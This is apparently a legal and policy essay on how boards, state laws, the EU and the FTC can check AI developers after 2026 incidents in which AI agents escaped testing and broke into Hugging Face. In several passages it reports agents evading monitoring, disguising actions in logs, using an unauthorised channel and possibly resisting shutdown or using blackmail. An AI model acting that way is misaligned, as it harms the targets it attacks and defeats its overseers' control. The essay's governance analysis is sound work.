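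The trust's majority on Anthropic's seven-seat board is also less secure than it sounds. The trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, will sit on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the trust and the founders disagreed about a model, each side might start with three votes, and the trust could not replace the seventh director by itself.

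The trust has been slow to use even the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October one of the trust's four seats on the board had been empty since May. The vacancy made a tie possible, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break it. But the trust was entitled to advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so it would at least have had time to object.

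Anthropic's founders now hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. If a simple majority of the founders decides how to use the special share, four people can control the general vote.

Shareholders can also override the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's designers explain that, as a "failsafe", a supermajority of shareholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority grows over time. According to Fried and Reiter, a supermajority can also terminate the trust and remove the directors the trust elected. The charter that loops examined before the flotation contains no such power. The power is presumably in the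 trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and present it as a protection for investors. That was a fair description in May, but the public offering may have changed who holds the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors may no longer be able to do so without the founders' support.

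If the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust neglect their duties, the public cannot enforce the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company and certain large, long-term shareholders can enforce it. Neither the company nor these shareholders represent the people an escaped model might harm.

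Anthropic's arrangement does more to protect the founders from investors than to protect the public from the founders. That may be enough while the founders are cautious, and they have reasons to be. But a safety body is most useful when management is wrong, and in that case OpenAI's committee has a more direct power than Anthropic's trust. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

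### What management stopped in 2026

The decisions to stop work in 2026 reached the public as management decisions. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

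A few days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is the clearest known case of a developer holding back a finished product because it might lose control of the product.

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. But in February it had dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from the share-offering document that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the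 rest of the industry does too.

It is not known whether OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust asked for any of these measures. If managers acted alone, the pauses show that the companies can stop but give little evidence about whether anyone could force them to.

The pauses are useful evidence that directors acted in good faith. An investor could complain about the lost revenue, but courts rarely second-guess an informed decision to delay a product, and OpenAI's directors are not allowed to put revenue first on safety questions.

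### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The accord calls for each company to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

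OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees, so the auditor is likely to matter more to them than the committee requirement. The accord could also have an indirect legal effect, because an auditor who reports an escape to a board committee gives the directors knowledge of it, and a board that then does nothing is much closer to bad faith. If a company signed the accord but never set up the committee, a shareholder could use its signature as evidence that the directors knew what they should have done.

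### The argument about self-appointed guardians

Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter agree this can happen, but they are more concerned that guardians will do too much. Nobody can dismiss a fully independent guardian, and a goal such as benefiting humanity is too vague for anyone to reward or punish guardians based on their progress towards it.

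Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. Then in July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. Several US states sold Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner the permanent right to sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the board hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what it wanted.

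In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. When an executive objected that the board's duty couldn't be to let the company die, one director answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Several of the researchers most concerned with safety later started competing companies.

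The OpenAI example is less convincing than the Ben & Jerry's one. It is not clear that safety was the main reason for the dismissal, which an independent review attributed to a breakdown in trust (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The episode is also at least as consistent with the usual criticism that guardians may be too weak rather than too strong. The directors had complete legal control but lost within a week because the employees and Microsoft had more practical power.

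Two cases are also a small sample. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this and say that guardians might work well elsewhere for a long time. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The case for guardians is that investors' interests are a poor guide when the worst losses would fall on other people. An investor in an AI developer can lose only the investment, but can gain many times that amount if a risky model succeeds. Public regulators may be too slow or know too little to step in, and the public benefit form gives outsiders no right to sue. Someone inside the company who does not profit from a release can at least refuse it. Investors also know about this arrangement before they buy shares, and OpenAI used to tell its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

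Fried and Reiter accept that AI could threaten humanity, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI should have independent guardians. They doubt that guardians at one or two companies would achieve much, because competitors would take the opportunities those companies gave up. This objection is serious when the danger is that some developer will build a dangerous model, but weaker for an incident like the one in July, where stopping one company's tests would have spared Hugging Face.

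The kind of power a guardian has probably matters as much as its independence. Dismissing a chief executive puts the whole company at risk, so guardians will hesitate to do it and everyone else will resist. Suspending one test or release puts much less at risk. A committee that can order a suspension on its own authority is more likely to act in time than a trust that first has to change the board, and less likely to cause the kind of disaster Fried and Reiter fear.

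### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks. Anthropic's filing spends 93 of its 335 pages on them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On loss of control, it says that models could resist being shut down, use blackmail to stay in operation, or get into other organisations' systems against the user's intentions, and that the consequences could become more severe as models become more autonomous.

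Anthropic also warns about using its own models to build their successors. Flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly. It says that people harmed by its models could sue and that it may be unable to insure itself adequately.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating AI control mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, which makes Anthropic sound like a normal company. The criticism of its tone seems fair, but Anthropic does tell prospective shareholders that its product might resist being switched off, which few companies have done.

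Under federal securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document, including its warnings, was materially misleading. The company is liable even if it was careful, but directors can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation. Unlike in an oversight suit, the damages go to the investors, who do not have to prove bad faith. Directors therefore have a strong reason to find out about escapes before they sign the document.

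Courts have also held that it can be misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. This matters for Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. An investor who loses money after another escape will therefore find it hard to argue that Anthropic concealed the general danger. The investor could more easily argue concealment if the company knew about a particular incident and left it out.

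The same pages would help shareholders in an oversight suit, because Anthropic's directors could hardly deny that control of its models is "mission critical" after describing the danger at such length.

Anthropic also warns in the filing that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities at shareholders' expense. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November the company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. If the board held back a major model, the company would lose the revenue from it but would still owe much of that money.

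## Laws that reach the model: incident reports, recall and deletion

The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, but a few laws deal with the model itself without shutting down the company that made it. Three American states require developers to report certain incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to take a model off the market and fine it for refusing, and the FTC has made companies destroy models they built with data they had no right to use. These laws fit the attack on Hugging Face badly because most of them deal with extreme harm, released products or misused data, and the main attacker was an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing.

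### What California counts as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these companies must report:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and death or bodily injury results.
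2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the types the law lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

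The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Even if OpenAI had been required to report 80 of the losses of control that California alleges, and had reported none, the penalties for those failures would total at most $80 million.

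Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Another Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut a model down in an emergency. The enacted law has no such requirement. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a kill switch and yearly outside audits, Mission Local reports. SB 53 lets the state penalise a developer for keeping quiet about a dangerous model, but gives nobody the power to order the model switched off.

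### Whether OpenAI had to report the July attack

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had reached the same conclusion in July, saying that the law covers only incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the article omits incidents involving deception, which the law also covers, and the exclusion for testing is narrower than the article suggests.

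The three categories that require actual harm do not apply, since the agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The deception category comes much closer to applying, because the agents used an unauthorised message board and some disguised their actions in the logs. The exclusion probably does not cover this, since the hacking test was not designed to find out whether the agents would deceive OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the safeguards off invites every kind of evasion, but that reading would extend the exclusion to almost any security test.

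It would be harder to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hugging Face itself contained the break-in, and the damage was modest. But the category concerns the risk that the behaviour reveals, not the damage it caused. A similar group of agents that got into a hospital network or a payment system could do far more harm.

The case for reporting is therefore stronger than Snow suggested. He also spoke before METR published its findings on the altered logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not address deception. A judge could decide the point only if the attorney general sued under SB 53.

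A report would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of an internal service on 5 July. Even if that was already a reportable incident, the report was not due until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Reports are also confidential. The office can pass them to other public bodies, but it does not have to warn companies at risk. Its first annual summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals.

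On 21 August OpenAI asked California to broaden its AI law to cover models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the July attack well and does not require an injury or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to pass the change.

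### A developer's own promises

Another part of SB 53 may be easier for California to use. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that addresses internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, the commitments in a framework are legally binding. If OpenAI had promised a precaution and then left it out of the July tests, the attorney general could sue without proving that a critical safety incident had occurred.

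But the developer writes the promises, so it has a reason to keep them vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model acting on its own. The group said OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

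SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Large developers must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report them internally, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Those reports could become evidence in a shareholder suit over ignored warnings.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, copy California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word.

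| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
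| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
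| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Power to order a recall | No | No | No |

The shorter deadline could make a difference. If a 72-hour rule had covered the 5 July takeover of OpenAI's internal service, the state would have heard about it by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But these laws would still have given the officials who read the report no power to stop the tests.

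The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, drops this ban. It also cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or "factor" was responsible for the harm. California's AB 316, by contrast, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

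Both states will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model there. The statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law makes filing conditional on the model being safe, as a licence might. In Illinois, a developer that refuses to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must annually check whether the company follows its own framework. An audit could uncover a practice such as restarting tests after an escape, if the framework covered it. In July 2026, by comparison, OpenAI could decide what METR was allowed to investigate.

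A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would fix the most obvious gap in the state definition. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Act would count a loss of control as an incident with no minimum for casualties or damage. The July attack would qualify. The post objects that the government would learn about many more incidents but could still act only on the largest.

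### The European Union's recall power

The European Union's AI Act requires more than incident reports. It regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that lists loss of control among the risks to assess and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

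The Commission acts through its AI Office. A case that ended in a recall could develop like this:

1. The AI Office demands documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert.
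3. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its promises binding and close the case.
4. Otherwise, the Commission can request safety measures, or request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act uses the word "request", and the Commission cannot switch off a model itself. But a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same limit applies if a developer refuses to hand over information or give access to the model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

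As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have used this power. The power would be better suited to a model with a lasting defect than to an attack in progress, because even a quick investigation would probably take weeks, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about three days.

The Act also limits what the Commission could do about the July attack. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and nobody can recall a model that was never released. According to KQED, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside a more capable pre-release model. If OpenAI was offering Sol in Europe, the Commission could ask whether the attack revealed a systemic risk in Sol, but it could not use the recall power to stop OpenAI from testing the unreleased model in California.

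### Recalling a model that others have copied

The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal means keeping it from reaching more users. The definitions were written for whole systems and don't specifically cover model weights, so what a recall involves depends on who has a copy of the weights.

A recall is technically easy if the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers connect over the internet. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users too much. A recall is harder commercially, because businesses may have built products on the model. The developer could give them an older version instead, as OpenAI did.

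Regulators of physical products already treat a software change as a recall. After one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and installed a corrected version. California had by then suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The state could take the cars off the road without a trial because Cruise, unlike an AI developer, needed its permission to operate.

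After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs, but it cannot erase copies on other people's computers. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta sent takedown requests, but the weights kept circulating. People can also modify published weights and release them under a different name, which makes the copies harder to find.

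A recall would probably still lead large cloud companies and reputable businesses to stop using the model, so fewer people would run it on powerful hardware. European authorities could also act against companies that kept offering products based on it. But a recall would not stop a thief, or a model that had copied itself to a computer its developer could not find. Regulators would therefore have to step in before a dangerous model's weights are published, because the decision to publish matters more than any later power of recall.

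### Compensation under the EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides for compensation, which a recall does not. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products, but a developer that substantially modifies one after that date may bring it under the new rules. This could happen often with AI models, which developers update every few months.

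The directive defines software, including AI, as a product, a point on which American courts are still divided. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A contract cannot exclude this liability, so a cap like the one in Cursor's terms would not limit a consumer's valid claim.

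The directive also helps claimants who cannot inspect a model. Once they have presented a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose it, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

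If a family's AI agent deletes their photographs while tidying a hard drive, they could claim the cost of recovering them. They would not have to find the flaw in the model, because they could argue that an agent that destroys files nobody asked it to touch has obviously malfunctioned. A recall would also help the family, because courts must take recalls into account when deciding whether a product was defective. A developer therefore has a legal reason to hesitate before recalling a model voluntarily. In the United States, the rule on later repairs mostly removes that reason.

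If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the claimant can sue a company that stores and ships the product, though this is of little use for downloaded software. A distributor can be liable if it fails to name a responsible company within a month. The AI Act separately requires non-European developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, with some exceptions for open-source models. Claimants could argue that this representative is also liable under the directive, but courts have not yet decided this.

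The directive would not help Hugging Face or PocketOS, because only individuals can claim under it. Even they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for work or for the loss of data used professionally. A maker is also not liable for a product it never placed on the market, which rules out most claims over an internal test. Unless a member state has abolished the defence, a developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers that have publicly warned about their models escaping would have trouble using that defence.

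A second proposal, the Commission's AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier for businesses as well as individuals to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI system had harmed them. In some cases courts would have presumed the link between the carelessness and what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company attacked by an escaped agent therefore still depends on the ordinary negligence law of its own country.

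Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant usually can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and a claimant harmed by the delay may be able to seek compensation from the state.

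### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC has made companies destroy models, which goes further than any recall. It acts mainly under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Three settlements show how the remedy works.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. It let users believe that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default. The company used their photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC treated this conduct as deception and ordered the company to delete the photos from closed accounts and any facial recognition models developed with users' pictures. By then the company had renamed itself Paravision, and it said its newest model did not use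 data from the app. If so, deletion was less of a punishment because the company already had a replacement.

**WW International**, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo that collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. In 2022 it agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. The case relied on a federal children's online privacy law, which, unlike section 5, allows a financial penalty for a first violation.

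Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of shops. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC alleged that the company had unfairly failed to take reasonable precautions and had broken an earlier order on data security. In the 2023 settlement, Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them, and to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Because Rite Aid was in Chapter 11, the settlement also needed the bankruptcy court's approval.

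The reasoning behind the Everalbum and WW orders is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it obtained unlawfully. That reasoning does not extend to a model that was trained lawfully and later broke into somebody's computers. The FTC would need a different justification for deleting such a model, because deletion would take away a dangerous tool rather than an unlawful gain.

Rite Aid is a better precedent because the FTC's complaint was mainly about careless use of the system. To prove a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh the injury. People whose private files an agent copied from Hugging Face could hardly have avoided that. The FTC could allege that running hacking agents without adequate monitoring was an unfair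 practice, even if OpenAI had acquired all its training data lawfully.

Even if the FTC won on that point, it would still have to justify destroying the model. Courts require the FTC's orders to be reasonably related to the unlawful conduct, so if the monitoring was at fault, the natural remedy would be an order to fix it. The five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition suggests a better remedy. The FTC could prohibit a developer from running hacking tests on a particular model until an outside expert had approved the containment. Deletion would be easier to defend if the developer had repeatedly failed to contain the same model and no lesser measure had worked.

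It is also uncertain whether a court would let the FTC force an unwilling company to delete a model. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed the deletion. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have a strong reason to contest such an order, and could argue that Congress never gave the agency the power to destroy lawful property.

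Deletion can also destroy evidence. Besides the records that attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve, investigators may need the model itself to repeat a test or check the company's account. A judge could instead order the developer to take the model offline, store the weights securely and delete them only after the related cases end. But the order would work only if the developer held every copy.

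## Dissolving a company for breaking the law

A state can dissolve a company it chartered even though the company's AI model remains, whereas the FTC's deletion orders destroyed models and left the companies in business. Supporters and critics both call dissolution the corporate death penalty, and some campaigners and academics want attorneys general to use it on AI developers. American courts once dissolved companies for selling dyed margarine or owning too much farmland, but they have hardly ever dissolved a large business that was still operating.

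### From royal writ to state statute

A case to dissolve a company for breaking the law is traditionally called quo warranto, Latin for "by what authority". *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright* (Hall, 2026) traces it to medieval England, where the king's lawyers used the writ to make people prove their right to a privilege or office. Henry VIII later gave the attorney general the sole right to seek it, and most American states still follow that rule. In 1683 Charles II used the writ to take away the City of London's status as a corporation.

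American legislatures at first created each company by a separate statute that set out what the company could do, and a company that went further risked losing its charter. In 1819 the US Supreme Court held that a charter was a contract, which a state could not simply cancel. States responded by writing a right to revoke into new charters, statutes and constitutions. By 1995, according to Hall, 49 states and the District of Columbia had laws allowing revocation. States can still revoke charters today, although founders now get them by filing a form.

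### What an attorney general has to prove

Delaware's law matters most here because OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. The Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2023) lets the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers, but only if the attorney general asks it to. The Delaware Code of 2016 also let the attorney general act on behalf of "a proper party", but the current text omits those words. Hugging Face could therefore send the attorney general evidence but could not bring the case itself.

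The Delaware Code requires the attorney general to start proceedings in one situation, when a company has disobeyed a Delaware court's writ of mandamus (an order to perform a legal duty) for 30 days and the other side reports it.

The table compares the Delaware provision with those of California and New York.

| | Delaware | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Abuse, misuse or nonuse of corporate powers | Serious violation of the statutes on corporations; fraudulent abuse of corporate powers | Persistently fraudulent or illegal business; abuse of powers contrary to public policy |
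| Who can sue for lawbreaking | Attorney general | Attorney general, including on a private person's complaint | Attorney general |
| Time to correct the fault | None in the provision | 30 days' notice, if the company can correct it | None in the provision |
| What the court can do | Revoke the charter and appoint trustees or receivers | Dissolve the company or grant lesser relief | Dissolve the company if the public interest favours it |

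Delaware's legislature did not define "misuse", so judges have to. In the 1950s, one judge suggested that it could include continued serious crimes by a company's agents in the course of their duties. H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a note in an online law casebook, describes revocation as a rare remedy for crimes that are "severe and continual".

Quo warranto is a civil case, so the state does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt. It may not need proof of intent either. In 1901 Ohio's Supreme Court dissolved a savings company that had issued illegal certificates, and held that a public abuse justified dissolution whether or not the company meant to mislead anyone. An Illinois medical college that sold degrees for $25 lost its charter without any finding that it had committed a crime.

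These cases suggest a way around the gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a company commits no crime if nobody intended its agents to break in. An attorney general could argue that repeatedly letting agents loose on other people's computers is itself a misuse of corporate powers. The argument would be new, and a judge might well ask which law the developer had broken. If the state cited a computer-crime statute, it would again have to prove knowledge or intent.

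California and New York can use their dissolution laws only on companies formed there. They could still try to expel a Delaware company, as Missouri expelled an Indiana-chartered Standard Oil company for restraining competition. The US Supreme Court upheld that expulsion in 1912 but avoided deciding whether the expulsion could interfere with trade between states. A developer that serves the whole country over the internet would strongly contest expulsion on that ground. The threat of expulsion from California would still be serious for OpenAI, which has its headquarters there.

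### What happens after revocation

After a company loses its charter, the Delaware Code lets the court appoint trustees or receivers to wind up its affairs. The court can also make any "just and equitable" orders about the company's assets. If the company is solvent, a great deal may remain for its shareholders after it pays its creditors.

A dissolved Delaware company can still sue and be sued for three years. Even after that, people who discover their injuries late may have a remedy. In *Anderson v. Krafft Murphy* (2013), an asbestos case, the Delaware Supreme Court held that an old insurance policy could count as a dissolved company's property and that a court could appoint a receiver to deal with claims against the company. Victims of an escaped AI system could use the same rule if the developer had suitable insurance.

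### How states have used the power

In the most famous case, Ohio's attorney general sued the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1890. The company had handed control of its business to a group of trustees who ran most of the American oil industry. In 1892 the state's Supreme Court ordered it to leave the trust but let it keep its charter instead of dissolving it, partly because the state had waited more than five years to sue. The company was slow to obey, and in 1899 its owners reorganised the whole group under a New Jersey corporation.

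Smaller companies fared worse. A dairy company in Ohio coloured its margarine to look like butter and refused to admit inspectors. It argued that the state should prosecute it rather than revoke its charter. In 1900 the court revoked the charter for "persistent, defiant, and flagrant" violations, saying that a small fine would not deter a business "possessed of ample means". In 1942 the US Supreme Court upheld the dissolution of a Puerto Rican sugar company that owned 12,188 acres when the legal limit was 500.

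Some courts thought dissolution was too harsh a penalty. In 1912 a trial judge revoked the charter of a baseball club in Nashville for playing on Sundays, but Tennessee's Supreme Court reversed the decision because the offence was so minor.

Recent dissolutions have mostly involved nonprofits or businesses that had already collapsed. In 1998 New York's attorney general, Dennis Vacco, went to court to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, two nonprofits funded by cigarette makers. He accused them of being propaganda arms of the industry. The council accepted a plan of dissolution. The cigarette makers kept selling cigarettes, but in a national settlement that November they agreed to close both bodies, preserve their records and never recreate the council.

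Delaware's best-known recent case concerned Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, including the prostitution of children. The state sued four Backpage companies in November 2018, citing the companies' guilty pleas, according to Delaware News. In June 2019 the companies agreed to lose their legal existence. The federal government had already shut down the website, so the judgment did not close a working business.

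Delaware has been more cautious with large employers. In 2010, an explosion at a mine owned by the coal company Massey Energy killed 29 people. Campaigners later urged Delaware's attorney general to revoke Massey's charter because of its safety record, as YES! Magazine's *How to End Corporate Rule* (2012) recounts. In a shareholder case over the disaster, a Delaware judge wrote that the state does not charter lawbreakers, but Massey kept its charter and a competitor bought the company.

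### Why the NRA survived

In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group that New York had chartered in 1871. She accused its leaders of spending its money on themselves. The suit had a recent precedent in the Donald J. Trump Foundation, which agreed to dissolve in 2018 after James's predecessor accused it of serving Trump's personal and political interests. The New Republic's *New York's Punishment May Not Fit the NRA's Crime* doubted that dissolution was proportionate.

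The judge agreed in March 2022 and dismissed the dissolution claims, but let the other claims proceed. He called the allegations serious, but thought the alleged misconduct had harmed the NRA and its members more than the public, and that narrower remedies could address it. He also thought dissolution would affect the free speech of millions of members. In 2024 a jury found that the former chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, had cost the NRA $5.4 million, and the judge barred him from its management for ten years.

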